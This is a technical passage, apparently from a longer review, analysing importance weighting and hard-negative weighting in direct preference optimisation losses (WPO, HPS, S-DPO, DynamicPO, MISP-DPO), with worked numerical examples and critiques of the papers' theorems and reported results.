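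$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\mu(y_c|x)\,\mu(y_r|x)}$$

WPO's weight is proportional to this only if μ is uniform, meaning that the source is equally likely to write every possible response, which isn't true of any useful language model.

The error is easiest to see with single responses. Suppose the policy writes short answers 60% of the time and long ones 40%, while the source writes short answers 20% of the time and long ones 80%. The correct weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for short answers and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for long ones, which raise the share of short answers in the weighted data from 20% to the policy's 60%. WPO's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise it only to 27%. If the policy had written the data itself, no correction would be needed, but WPO's weights would still raise the share from 60% to 69%.

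This problem doesn't appear in the thought experiment because the dataset there is treated as a list in which each pair appears once. In a real dataset, the source has already made some kinds of response more common than others. Ackermann and colleagues say the aligned weights have the same flaw, which is true in general because those weights still don't depend on μ. But alignment does help when the policy wrote the data. The correct ratio is then 1 for every response, and sampled alignment gives long on-policy responses roughly equal weights.

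Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply DPO's loss by the correct ratio, treating the reference model as the source of the responses. They show that this gives an unbiased estimate of online DPO's loss, provided that both models can produce the same responses.

The ratio is meant to correct how DPO penalises drift from the reference model. Near the start of training, DPO's loss contains a term proportional to the squared difference between the two implicit rewards. If the current policy generated the pairs, the gradient of this term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. With stored pairs, the match weakens as the policy changes, and the term can raise the probability of responses outside the data. In a small example with four possible actions,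 the two gradients could point in opposing directions when β was small. With the ratio, they stayed closely aligned at every β tested.

### What the full correction costs

The ratio is hard to use because it varies so much between pairs. When the reference model wrote the data, the ratio equals exp((s(y_c) + s(y_r))/β). In the four-response example, with β = 0.1, the pair of Y and A would have a weight of 148, the pair of Y and B 7.4, and the pair of Y and C 0.05. The first pair would have 95% of the total weight, although all the implicit rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.3. The ratio nearly eliminates the push against C, whereas WPO's length-normalised weight barely reduces it. However, the ratio also makes training depend on very few pairs.

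Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, which adds some bias but lowers the variance. With a cap of 1, the three weights would be 1, 1 and 0.05. They report that their method reduces the loss of quality in long training runs, especially at small β.

Ackermann and colleagues, who use the ratio to retrain the reward model during RLHF, go much further and raise it to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. This would turn the example's weights of 148, 7.4 and 0.05 into 1.005, 1.002 and 0.997. They compare the small exponent to averaging the ratio over tokens, which is much like what WPO's length normalisation does to its numerator. Both methods give up most of the exact correction to keep the weights stable.

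Even so, their method won 71.7% of comparisons with reference summaries when tested on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, against 59.6% for ordinary RLHF. A version that changed only the reference point of the KL penalty, without retraining the reward model, reached 67.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems not to have come from the ratio, though each figure comes from a single run.

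The source's probabilities may also be unavailable. Ackermann and colleagues accept that treating the source as uniform may be reasonable when it is unknown, but say developers usually have access to it. Developers do have access when their own model wrote the responses, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how probable a stored answer in UltraFeedback was under GPT-4. WPO's main experiments therefore could not use the full correction. The objection undermines the claim that WPO simulates on-policy training, but the weight may still be a useful rule of thumb.

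### Later comparisons with DPO

Ackermann and colleagues also compared WPO with DPO. The starting model wrote the responses, and a large reward model labelled them and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against reference responses.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 |
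| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 |

WPO did better in three cases and worse in three, although Ackermann and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. Only the first row averages several runs. The test was also not ideal for WPO. The data were on-policy at the start of training, which left less for the weights to correct, and the researchers used length-normalised weights without alignment because the public code had no other version.

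The two groups also reported different results from longer training. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-base for five passes over UltraFeedback, DPO deteriorated sharply after the second pass, while WPO remained stable. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, both methods worsened with longer training.

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, October 2026) tests an arrangement close to the one that the one-sided experiment favours. Vu, Zhao and Wang trained two models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The chosen responses were expert speech, either human recordings or the output of a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. The rejected responses were the trained model's own initial attempts, so they were on-policy when training began. The table gives the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser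 gets wrong, at β = 0.1.

| Model and expert | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 |

The choice of expert mattered far more than the weights. WPO and DPO were close in three of the four rows. Both made the models worse when the experts were human recordings and better when the expert was Qwen3-TTS. On a second test set, WPO did better than DPO in one case and worse in three.

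WPO also failed in the same way as DPO. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 for CosyVoice with human recordings, the error rate rose to 29.78% under DPO and 25.57% under WPO. It stayed below 4% under APO-zero and NCA, two losses that act on the chosen and rejected responses separately. Vu and colleagues point out that WPO changes the influence of each pair but still trains only the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both responses can become less probable. In this run, the average log-probability per token of the model's initial attempts fell by 22.3 under DPO and 8.4 under WPO, so the weight may have slowed the fall, but it did not prevent the rise in errors.

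These results are single estimates, and an extra weight somewhat complicates the comparison. Vu and colleagues multiplied every loss by this weight, which favoured pairs whose chosen response was moderately probable under the starting model. In a separate test with DPO and APO-zero, the extra weight did no better than equal weights.

Fresher rejected responses may have done harm in one of the study's experiments. CosyVoice first learned from speech that began with Qwen3-TTS tokens and continued with its own. It then generated new rejected responses and trained against those, with full expert speech as the chosen responses. During this second phase, WPO's error rate rose by 1.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.39) and DPO's rose by 1.04. Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting the improved model's output may have discouraged what it had just learned. The cause is uncertain,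 because the chosen responses changed at the same time and the optimiser restarted. But the explanation is plausible, since the new responses counted as rejected only because the model had generated them, however good they were.

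## Weighting each rejected response inside the loss

Gap weights, LiPO-λ and WPO all multiply the loss of a whole pair. Hard Preference Sampling (HPS; Zou et al., ICML 2025) instead compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once. It weights each rejected response separately inside the logarithm, with the largest weights on the best rejected responses.

### One chosen response against all the others

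HPS builds on a loss without weights. For a chosen response y_c and N rejected responses y_1 to y_N, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(y_c)}}{e^{s(y_c)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(y_i)}}$$

The fraction is the Plackett-Luce probability that y_c ranks first. The loss uses only this probability and omits the terms for later ranks. With one rejected response, it is the DPO loss.

The downward push on a rejected response equals its share of the denominator. In the four-response example, the values of e^s are 1.221 for Y, 1.350 for A, 1.000 for B and 0.607 for C, which add up to 4.178. Training pushes A down with a strength of 1.350/4.178 = 0.323, B with 0.239 and C with 0.145. It pushes Y up with the sum of the three, 0.708.

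Zou and colleagues object that this loss treats all rejected responses equally. That is true at the first training step, when every implicit reward is zero. Later, how hard the loss pushes down each rejected response depends on the policy's own scores, but not on the rater's quality scores. In the example, it pushes A down 2.2 times as hard as C, compared with 1.6 times in separate DPO pairs.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) had already used this loss in recommender systems. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, they called it S-DPO and applied it to language models that predict which item a user will choose next. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) writes the loss as −log σ(log z), where z is e^s for the chosen item divided by the sum of e^s over the rejected items. The two forms are the same because σ(log z) = z/(1 + z). Chen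 and colleagues found that several rejected items worked better than one, which they attribute to S-DPO's built-in emphasis on hard negatives. They also report that the implicit rewards of chosen items rose more steadily than under DPO.

### The HPS weights

HPS adds the rater's opinion. With q for the quality score, the weight of a rejected response and the resulting loss are

$$v_i = \frac{e^{\gamma q(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\gamma q(y_j)}}, \qquad L_{\text{HPS}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y_c)}}{e^{s(y_c)} + N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, e^{s(y_i)}}$$

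The weights v add up to 1, so multiplying them by N makes the average inside weight 1. When γ = 0, every inside weight is 1 and the loss is the same as the unweighted loss. A positive γ gives more weight to the better rejected responses, and a negative γ gives more weight to the worse ones.

With γ = 5, the quality scores of A, B and C (0.8, 0.4 and 0) give e⁴ = 54.6, e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each by their total of 62.99 gives the weights in the table.

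| Response | Push, no weights | Weight, γ = 5 | Push, γ = 5 | Weight, γ = −5 | Push, γ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.687 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.239 | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| C | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.867 | 0.491 |
| Total | 0.708 | 1 | 0.761 | 1 | 0.620 |

At γ = 5, the push on the near miss more than doubles and is about 120 times the push on the useless answer. The total push can never exceed 1, so a larger push on one rejected response leaves less for the others. A's inside weight is 3 × 0.867 = 2.6. Even if B and C had kept inside weights of 1, A's larger weight would have cut the push on B from 0.239 to 0.158.

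The column for γ = −5 matters because Zou and colleagues define γ as greater than 1 but raise it from −5 to 5 during their training runs. The runs therefore emphasise the worst responses first and near misses later. Moving from easy cases to hard ones may be sensible, but the early stage risks squeezing if the policy would almost never write the worst responses.

The effect of γ also depends on the scale of the scores. If the rater had used a scale from 0 to 10 and given A an 8 and B a 4, A's weight at γ = 5 would be nearly 500 million times B's, instead of 7.4 times. HPS would then give almost all the weight to the best rejected response.

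The weights don't depend on the chosen response's score. Zou and colleagues describe hard responses as those close in reward to the chosen one, but the formula gives the most weight to the best of the rejected responses, even if all of them are far worse than the chosen one.

### Inside weights as margins

Multiplying e^s by a weight w is the same as adding log w to s. The HPS loss can therefore be written as

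$$L_{\text{HPS}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-(s(y_c) - s(y_i) - m_i)}\Big), \qquad m_i = \log(N v_i)$$

The margin m_i is the extra lead that the chosen response needs over y_i to make y_i's term as small as it would be without weights. At γ = 5, the margins are 0.96 for A, −1.04 for B and −3.04 for C. With β = 0.1, A's margin means the ratio of Y's probability to A's must grow by a further factor of about 14,000. Y can lead B and C by less because their margins are negative.

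A margin can move the optimum, whereas an outside weight that is the same whichever response wins cannot. Suppose raters prefer response a to response b with probability p, and whichever response loses has a margin of m. With u for s(a) − s(b), the average loss is lowest where

$$p\,\sigma(m-u) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m+u)$$

For p = 0.9, the best u is 2.20 without a margin and 3.06 with an inside weight of 2.6 (m = 0.96). At β = 0.1, this increase multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5,300. HPS has no margin with a single rejected response, because the inside weight is then always 1, but longer lists produce the same kind of shift.

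If the labels never conflict, neither loss has a finite optimum, and the two kinds of weight behave alike once the chosen response is well ahead. At a lead of 4, a weight of 2.6 gives a push of 0.047 if it is outside and 0.045 if it is inside. They differ more when the policy is wrong. For the pair of Y and A, the outside weight gives 1.37 and the inside weight 0.74, because an inside weight can't raise the push above 1.

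Over a long training run, favouring near misses can leave them with lower implicit rewards than useless answers. Suppose the policy were a table with a separate score for every response. Without weights, training would gradually bring A, B and C to the same implicit reward. With γ = 5 throughout, it would bring the weighted terms to the same size, which puts A's implicit reward 4 below C's. A, the near miss, would then have lost far more of its original probability than C, the useless answer. Real models share parameters between responses, so the result would be less clear-cut, but the loss still pushes in this direction. That does no harm if every rejected response is dangerous, but if the near miss is an acceptable answer, it reverses the order that LiPO tries to teach.

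### A missing factor of N

Zou and colleagues print the HPS loss in two forms that don't agree. The first is the expectation form used above, which averages e^s over rejected responses drawn with probabilities v and multiplies the average by N. For training, they convert it with importance sampling, drawing rejected responses from their ordinary distribution p instead. The correct ratio for each response is v_i/p_i. If all N rejected responses are equally likely, p_i is 1/N and the ratio is N v_i. The printed empirical form uses v_i alone, so its sum over the rejected responses is

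$$N \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, e^{s(y_i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, e^{s(y_i)}$$

This is N times smaller than in the expectation form, and every margin is smaller by log N. In the example, the pushes on A, B and C at γ = 5 fall to 0.465, 0.047 and 0.004. Their proportions stay the same, but the total drops from 0.761 to 0.515. The empirical form also does not reduce to the unweighted loss at γ = 0.

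The difference is much larger for long lists. With 100 responses per prompt, as in the main HPS experiments, log N is 4.60. At β = 0.1, that changes the ratio of probabilities needed for the same loss by a factor of about 10²⁰. At the first training step, the total push is 0.99 in the expectation form and 0.5 in the empirical form, so reproducing the results requires knowing which version the released code implements.

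### When a runner-up is also a good answer

HPS puts the heaviest penalty on the rejected responses most likely to be acceptable. For prompts with two valid answers, Zou and colleagues suggest adding a second HPS loss, multiplied by a constant λ, that treats the runner-up as the chosen response. In the formula as printed, the first loss still includes the runner-up among the rejected responses.

If A in the example is a valid answer, the second loss may not be enough to protect it. At γ = 5, the first loss pushes A down with a strength of 0.687, while the second, which compares A with B and C, pushes it up with a strength of 0.585. At λ = 1, training would still make A less probable, and λ would have to exceed about 1.17 to reverse that. Removing A from the rejected responses in the first loss would be simpler.

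### The three theorems

Zou and colleagues support HPS with three theorems. The first concerns how much data the method needs. Let θ* be the parameters that reproduce the true rewards, d the number of parameters, m the number of prompts and n the number of responses per prompt. The theorem assumes that the size of the implicit reward never exceeds α₀, that the sizes of its first and second derivatives never exceed α₁ and α₂, and that θ* lies within a fixed distance of zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

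$$\|\theta_{\text{HPS}}-\theta^*\| \le C_1\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m\,\zeta^2}} - \frac{16\alpha_1^2\zeta-4\alpha_2}{m\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta=\frac{1}{2+(n-1)e^{2\alpha_0}+e^{-2\alpha_0}}$$

$$\|\theta_{\text{PL}}-\theta^*\| \le C_2\sqrt{\frac{n^4 e^{8\alpha_0}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}$$

C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the distance measures only parameter changes that alter the reward differences between responses in the dataset. The HPS bound is proportional to n/√m and the Plackett-Luce bound to n²/√m. Zou and colleagues conclude that HPS gets closer to the true rewards than Plackett-Luce does with the same data.

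This doesn't follow, because both results are upper bounds. If one error is at most 10 and another at most 100, the actual errors could be 9 and 2. If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, each later choice in a ranking adds information about the rewards. For the unweighted loss, fitting the whole ranking is therefore at least as accurate as fitting only the first choice, given enough data. The n² in the second bound probably comes from the method of proof.

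The proof for HPS also uses a different loss, which replaces the logarithm of the average of e^s with the average of s. This removes the softmax's emphasis on responses that the policy scores highly. For implicit rewards s of 3, 0 and −3 with equal weights, the logarithm is 1.95 and the average of s is 0.

Another gap in the proof is its assumption about the labels, that the chosen response wins with exactly the probability the altered loss assigns at θ*. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the HPS weights generally move the optimum away from the true rewards, so more data would not remove the error. For example, if three responses have true rewards and quality scores of 1, 0 and −1, and γ = 1, an HPS training step would on average lower the first two implicit rewards and raise the third, even if all three already matched the true rewards.

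According to Theorem 2, the HPS loss approaches the worst-case loss as γ goes to infinity. The worst-case loss puts all the weight on the rejected response that makes the loss largest, which is the one with the highest implicit reward. HPS, however, puts its weight on the one with the highest quality score, and the proof treats the two scores as interchangeable. In the example, A is highest on both, so the HPS loss does approach the worst case of 1.46. If the policy had shifted probability towards C, raising C's implicit reward to 1.0, the worst case would be 2.04, but the HPS loss would still approach 1.46. The theorem holds only if the rejected response with the highest quality score also has the highest implicit reward.

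Theorem 3 concerns the worst-case loss as N also goes to infinity. It assumes a finite set of ranks and concludes that the parameters that minimise this limiting loss also maximise

$$s(y_c) - \max_i s(y_i)$$

which is the chosen response's lead over its closest rival. This is nearly true by definition, since the limiting loss for a prompt is the negative of that lead. The limit drops the chosen response's own term from the denominator, so the push on a pair no longer weakens as the lead grows. In the example, with N = 3 and γ = 5, that term makes up 24% of the denominator.

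The theorem doesn't distinguish HPS from simpler losses either. If m is the preferred response's smallest lead over any of the N rejected responses, the unweighted loss lies between log(1 + e^(−m)) and log(1 + N e^(−m)). It can approach zero only if m keeps growing, so the unweighted loss also rewards a wide lead over the closest rejected response.

A wide lead also doesn't guarantee less harmful output, as Zou and colleagues suggest, because implicit rewards measure how much a response's probability has changed since training began. Suppose the chosen response's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and a harmful response's falls from 0.5 to 0.4. At β = 0.1, the chosen response's implicit reward is 0.48 higher, yet the policy is still four times as likely to write the harmful response.

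### When easy rejected responses drown out hard ones

Evidence that hard rejected responses need protection comes from recommender systems, where almost every item a user ignored can serve as a rejected response. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, studied what happens as the number of rejected items grows. Their main example is DMPO, a loss introduced in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024), which averages the implicit rewards of the rejected items:

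$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(s(y_c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(y_i)\Big)$$

DMPO gives every rejected item the same weight, however hard the item is. *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* presents this as an advantage. When γ = 0, the altered loss in the proof of Theorem 1 is the DMPO loss with an added margin of log N.

Hu and colleagues classed a rejected item as easy if the policy gave it a lower probability than the chosen item, and as hard otherwise. During DMPO training, the loss kept falling, but the share of hard items rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. They attribute this rise to the small share of the total gradient that the few hard items receive.

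The averaging also weakens the gradient because easy rejected items raise the average lead. Suppose one hard rejected item is level with the chosen item and 14 easy ones trail the chosen item by 4. The average lead is then 3.73, so the factor in the gradient is only 0.023, and the hard item gets a fifteenth of that, or 0.0016. Under S-DPO's softmax, the hard item would get 0.443 and the 14 easy ones would share 0.114.

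Hu and colleagues developed DynamicPO to protect the hard items. If the policy assigns any rejected items a higher probability than the chosen one, DynamicPO trains only on those rejected items. Otherwise, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the most probable cluster. It kept 3.4 items per example on average. DynamicPO also sets a separate β for each item it keeps, usually lower for harder items.

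In the test, the model had to pick a user's actual next item from a list of 21. The table gives the share of correct picks for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on LastFM, a dataset of music listening. MPPO is another loss that uses several rejected items.

| Loss | Best result without DynamicPO | 19 rejected items | 19 rejected items, DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 0.633 (3 items) | 0.594 | 0.685 |
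| MPPO | 0.692 (5 items) | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| S-DPO | 0.675 (19 items) | 0.675 | 0.684 |

DMPO and MPPO got worse when they had too many rejected items, while S-DPO improved from 0.639 with one item to 0.675 with 19. The LastFM figures are imprecise, however, because only a tenth of the dataset's 1,220 sequences were used for testing. DMPO's drop from its best result amounts to about five recommendations, and S-DPO's gain from DynamicPO amounts to about one.

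The results for DMPO on larger datasets are more convincing. With 15 rejected items, DynamicPO raised DMPO's accuracy from 0.535 to 0.673 on Goodreads (book reviews) and from 0.638 to 0.699 on Steam (video games). Most of the benefit came from selecting items. On LastFM, DMPO scored 0.585 with 15 rejected items. Adding only the separate β values raised this to 0.588, while adding only selection raised it to 0.659. Simply keeping the three most probable rejected items gave 0.649.

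Adding more rejected images can also make results worse. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that three per example worked best. Using five lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test of how well models interpret images, probably because the extra images were redundant or low-quality.

These experiments support giving hard rejected responses more influence. However, DynamicPO identifies hard responses by the policy's log-probabilities, whereas HPS uses a rater's scores. The unweighted softmax already gives more influence to responses that the policy scores highly, which may explain why S-DPO did not deteriorate and gained little from DynamicPO. Zou and colleagues compare HPS with pairwise DPO and Plackett-Luce but not with the unweighted softmax, so their results can't show how much the quality weights add.

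## Sampling one rejected response by quality

The full HPS loss uses the implicit reward of every rejected response, so each one has to pass through both the policy and the reference model. If computation grows in proportion to the number of responses, a list of 100 takes about 50 times as much as a pair. Zou and colleagues therefore draw a single rejected response at each training step. The probability of drawing response i is its HPS weight v_i, so a positive γ makes the better rejected responses more likely to be drawn. A reward model scores all the responses before training begins, so the draw adds almost no computation.

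### The loss for one draw

The full loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{HPS}} = \log\Big(1 + N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, e^{s(y_i)-s(y_c)}\Big)$$

The sum is the average of e^(s(y_i) − s(y_c)) when responses are drawn with probabilities v_i. Replacing that average with the value for one drawn response gives

$$\ell_i = \log\big(1 + N e^{s(y_i)-s(y_c)}\big) = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_i)-\log N\big)$$

This is DPO's loss for one pair with a margin of log N. The margin is 1.10 for three rejected responses and 4.60 for 99. It is the same whichever response comes up, so quality now affects only the chance of being drawn. Averaged over many draws, the loss is

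$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\ell_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_i)-\log N\big)$$

The weights are now outside the logarithm, so the single-sample version of HPS is a reweighted pairwise loss. It resembles the gap-weighted losses, except that it gives the largest weights to the best rejected responses when γ is positive.

This average is generally lower than the full loss, even though a single draw gives an unbiased estimate of the sum inside the logarithm. The function log(1 + Nx) is concave, meaning that it flattens as x grows, so by Jensen's inequality its average is never more than its value at the average x. More training steps don't remove this bias, which disappears only when all the rejected responses have the same implicit reward, as they do at the first step.

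The table shows how hard each version pushes down the rejected responses in the four-response example. The one-draw figures are averages over many draws.

| Response | Full loss, γ = 0 | One draw, γ = 0 | Full loss, γ = 5 | One draw, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.323 | 0.256 | 0.687 | 0.666 |
| B | 0.239 | 0.237 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| C | 0.145 | 0.199 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

At γ = 5, the two versions are close because A accounts for 87% of the draws. At γ = 0, the full loss pushes A down 2.2 times as hard as C, but the one-draw loss pushes it only 1.3 times as hard. In the full loss, the rejected responses share a denominator, so one that the policy favours reduces the push on the others, whereas the one-draw loss compares each response only with Y.

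### Counting the weight twice

There are two correct ways to estimate the sum from one response. One is to draw the response with probability v_i and add no further weight. The other is to draw it uniformly and multiply its term by N v_i. Zou and colleagues describe drawing with probability v_i and then putting the response into a formula that still contains v_i. Taken literally, this replaces the sum inside the logarithm, on average, with

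$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2\, e^{s(y_i)-s(y_c)}$$

Since v_i is proportional to e^(γq(y_i)), squaring it has the same effect on the relative weights as doubling γ. In the example, A's weight relative to B's rises from 7.4 to 54.6. The margin for a drawn response also changes from log N to log(N v_i), which further favours the better responses. The average push on A becomes about 25 times the push on B, compared with 8 times when the weight counts once.

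### Training set-up and cost

Zou and colleagues started from a Llama3-8B model that had already had supervised training. Their prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of single questions and answers. Another Llama 3 model, already trained with DPO, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward scored them. They trained for two passes over the data with β = 0.1, while raising γ in steps from −5 to 5.

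With one draw per step, two passes use at most two rejected responses per prompt. The first is mostly drawn while γ is negative, which favours poor responses, and the second while γ is positive, which favours near misses. A run of this length leaves out nearly all the harmful responses in the middle of a list, an omission for which Zou and colleagues criticise pairwise losses.

Training took 64.4 GPU hours with HPS, 62.8 with pairwise losses and 168.4 with Plackett-Luce, so HPS used 2.5% more GPU hours than pairwise training and 62% fewer than Plackett-Luce. These figures cover only fine-tuning, not writing and scoring the 100 responses. Plackett-Luce took only 2.7 times as many GPU hours as pairwise training, which is surprisingly low given that Zou and colleagues say the computation grows linearly with the number of responses. They don't explain the difference. They cite the saving in GPU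 hours as support for their first theorem, but that theorem concerns how much data a method needs, not how much computation.

### Flat rewards and wider margins

The main results for DPO's implicit reward appear below. The reward column gives scores from ArmoRM, a reward model that played no part in training. The margin is measured on test pairs as

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

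which is the difference in implicit rewards without the factor β.

| Loss | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF margin | PKU-SafeRLHF reward | PKU-SafeRLHF margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.425 | – | 0.406 | – |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.430 | −0.795 | 0.412 | −6.852 |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.431 | 0.349 | 0.417 | −5.441 |
| HPS | 0.430 | 2.723 | 0.407 | −5.359 |

On HH-RLHF, HPS and pairwise DPO have practically equal rewards but considerably different margins. HPS's margin of 2.723 means that the probability of a typical chosen response relative to the rejected one is about 15 times what it was under the reference model, compared with 1.4 times for pairwise DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS's margin is only 0.08 better than pairwise DPO's, and its reward is barely above the starting model's.

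Zou and colleagues also applied HPS to EXO, IPO, SPPO and NCA. On HH-RLHF, it raised the margins of these four methods by 0.01 to 0.88 over their pairwise versions, so the gain of 2.37 with DPO is unusually large. Zou and colleagues report an average improvement of 89% on HH-RLHF, but a percentage change has no clear meaning for a quantity that can be zero or negative.

The gain with DPO also depends on β. At β = 0.25, the margins on HH-RLHF were −0.146 for HPS and −0.206 for pairwise DPO, and at β = 1 pairwise DPO was slightly ahead. At β = 0.1, where HPS had its large lead, its policy had also moved further from the reference model, with a reported KL divergence on chosen test responses of 11.8, compared with 8.5 for DPO. Part of the wider margin may therefore come from a larger overall change in the policy.

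Longer lists increased HPS's margin. In the last two columns of the next table, the models trained on HH-RLHF face test pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Responses per prompt | DPO, HH-RLHF | HPS, HH-RLHF | DPO, PKU-SafeRLHF | HPS, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.600 | 0.856 | 1.191 |
| 20 | 0.227 | 0.822 | 0.870 | 1.620 |
| 50 | 0.279 | 1.645 | 1.319 | 2.164 |
| 100 | 0.349 | 2.723 | 1.346 | 5.725 |

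The log N margin in the one-draw loss also grows with the list, but it probably doesn't explain this pattern. At the first step, it raises the weight on a pair's gradient from DPO's 0.5 to 0.95 with 20 responses and 0.99 with 100. The weight barely changes between 20 and 100 responses, yet HPS's measured margin on HH-RLHF more than tripled. The choice of rejected response is a more likely cause, since a longer list contains responses closer in quality to the chosen one. The ArmoRM rewards on HH-RLHF stayed between 0.430 and 0.432 at every list size, so the wider margins brought no visible improvement in response quality.

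### What the margin says about harmful output

Zou and colleagues interpret a wider margin as a sign that the model will produce less harmful content, and a negative margin as a sign that it will produce more. Their own results on PKU-SafeRLHF don't fit this interpretation. After HPS training on that dataset, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's typically fell to about 1/210 of its original value, which should mean a much more harmful model. But when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses, with safety as one of its criteria, it preferred the HPS model's in 67.1% of cases and the starting model's in 5.2%. At least one of the two measures, the margin or the judge's preference, must be a poor guide to harm.

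A margin is measured on fixed pairs of responses, so it does not show how often the model itself writes harmful ones. A direct test would count the model's harmful answers to unsafe prompts, but Zou and colleagues report no such count. They also generated five responses per prompt and reported the highest-scoring one on each metric, so a model that gave dangerous instructions in four of the five could still score well.

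Some of the margins may also be wrong. Zou and colleagues report a second version of the margin that subtracts 0.01 times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. Those lengths don't depend on the model being tested, so the difference between the two versions should be the same for every method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it is about 0.61 for eight of the fifteen trained models, but ranges from −0.89 to 0.73 for the other seven. Either the methods were tested on different pairs or some figures contain errors. Between pairwise DPO and HPS, the difference varies by 0.23, which is more than HPS's lead of 0.08 on that dataset. On HH-RLHF, it varies by only 0.12, too little to explain HPS's lead there.

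HPS has a clearer advantage in the comparisons of written responses. In the human study mentioned earlier, HPS averaged 3.93 out of 5, pairwise DPO 3.82 and the starting model 3.63. Zou and colleagues give no margin of error, and with only 30 prompts, the 0.11 lead over DPO is uncertain. The rating criteria included safety, but the published scores combine it with correctness, helpfulness and clarity.

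Qwen's verdicts against the other trained models were as follows, with ties making up the rest.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF, HPS wins | HH-RLHF, HPS loses | PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS wins | PKU-SafeRLHF, HPS loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against pairwise DPO | 58.7% | 13.6% | 56.1% | 11.2% |
| Against Plackett-Luce | 57.6% | 13.9% | 57.7% | 10.4% |

These win rates are the strongest evidence that HPS improves responses, but they are hard to reconcile with the ArmoRM scores. HPS and pairwise DPO scored equally on HH-RLHF, and HPS scored lower on PKU-SafeRLHF.

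### The missing baselines

The pairwise baseline always trains the best response against the worst one in the list. With 100 responses, the worst may be so poor that the policy learns little from it. HPS could therefore do better just by using other rejected responses, whether or not it favours the best of them. Zhao and colleagues found that pairing the chosen response with each of the others beat pairing it only with the worst, even without quality weights.

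Zou and colleagues do not report a run that draws the rejected response at random, which would separate these explanations. Keeping γ at zero throughout would do this without changing the rest of the method. They also do not report a baseline that always pairs the best response with the second best, which would show whether moving from poor responses to near misses matters.

The margin may also favour HPS. In the paper's notation, it compares the best response with the second-ranked one. HPS emphasises such pairs late in training, while the baseline never uses them on long lists. If the test prompts have only their two original responses, the second-ranked response is also the worst, and HPS loses this advantage.

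### Choosing several rejected images

HPS samples some responses more often than others, and this is meant to affect what the model learns. Importance sampling normally cancels this effect by dividing by the sampling probability, so a better sampler reduces noise without changing the average gradient. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September 2025, uses this idea to justify MISP-DPO, a method for models that read both images and text.

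MISP-DPO keeps the response fixed and changes the image. If the response describes a red apple on a table, the matching photograph is the chosen image and a photograph of a pear could be a rejected one. The loss is the unweighted softmax loss from the previous section, with several rejected images in place of rejected responses. It trains the model to assign the description a higher probability with the matching image than with the others. MISP-DPO also adds a standard DPO loss on pairs of text responses.

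The method selects three rejected images for each example:

1. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors, encodes the prompt and each candidate image. The difference between the matching image's combined vector and a candidate's describes how the candidate departs from it.
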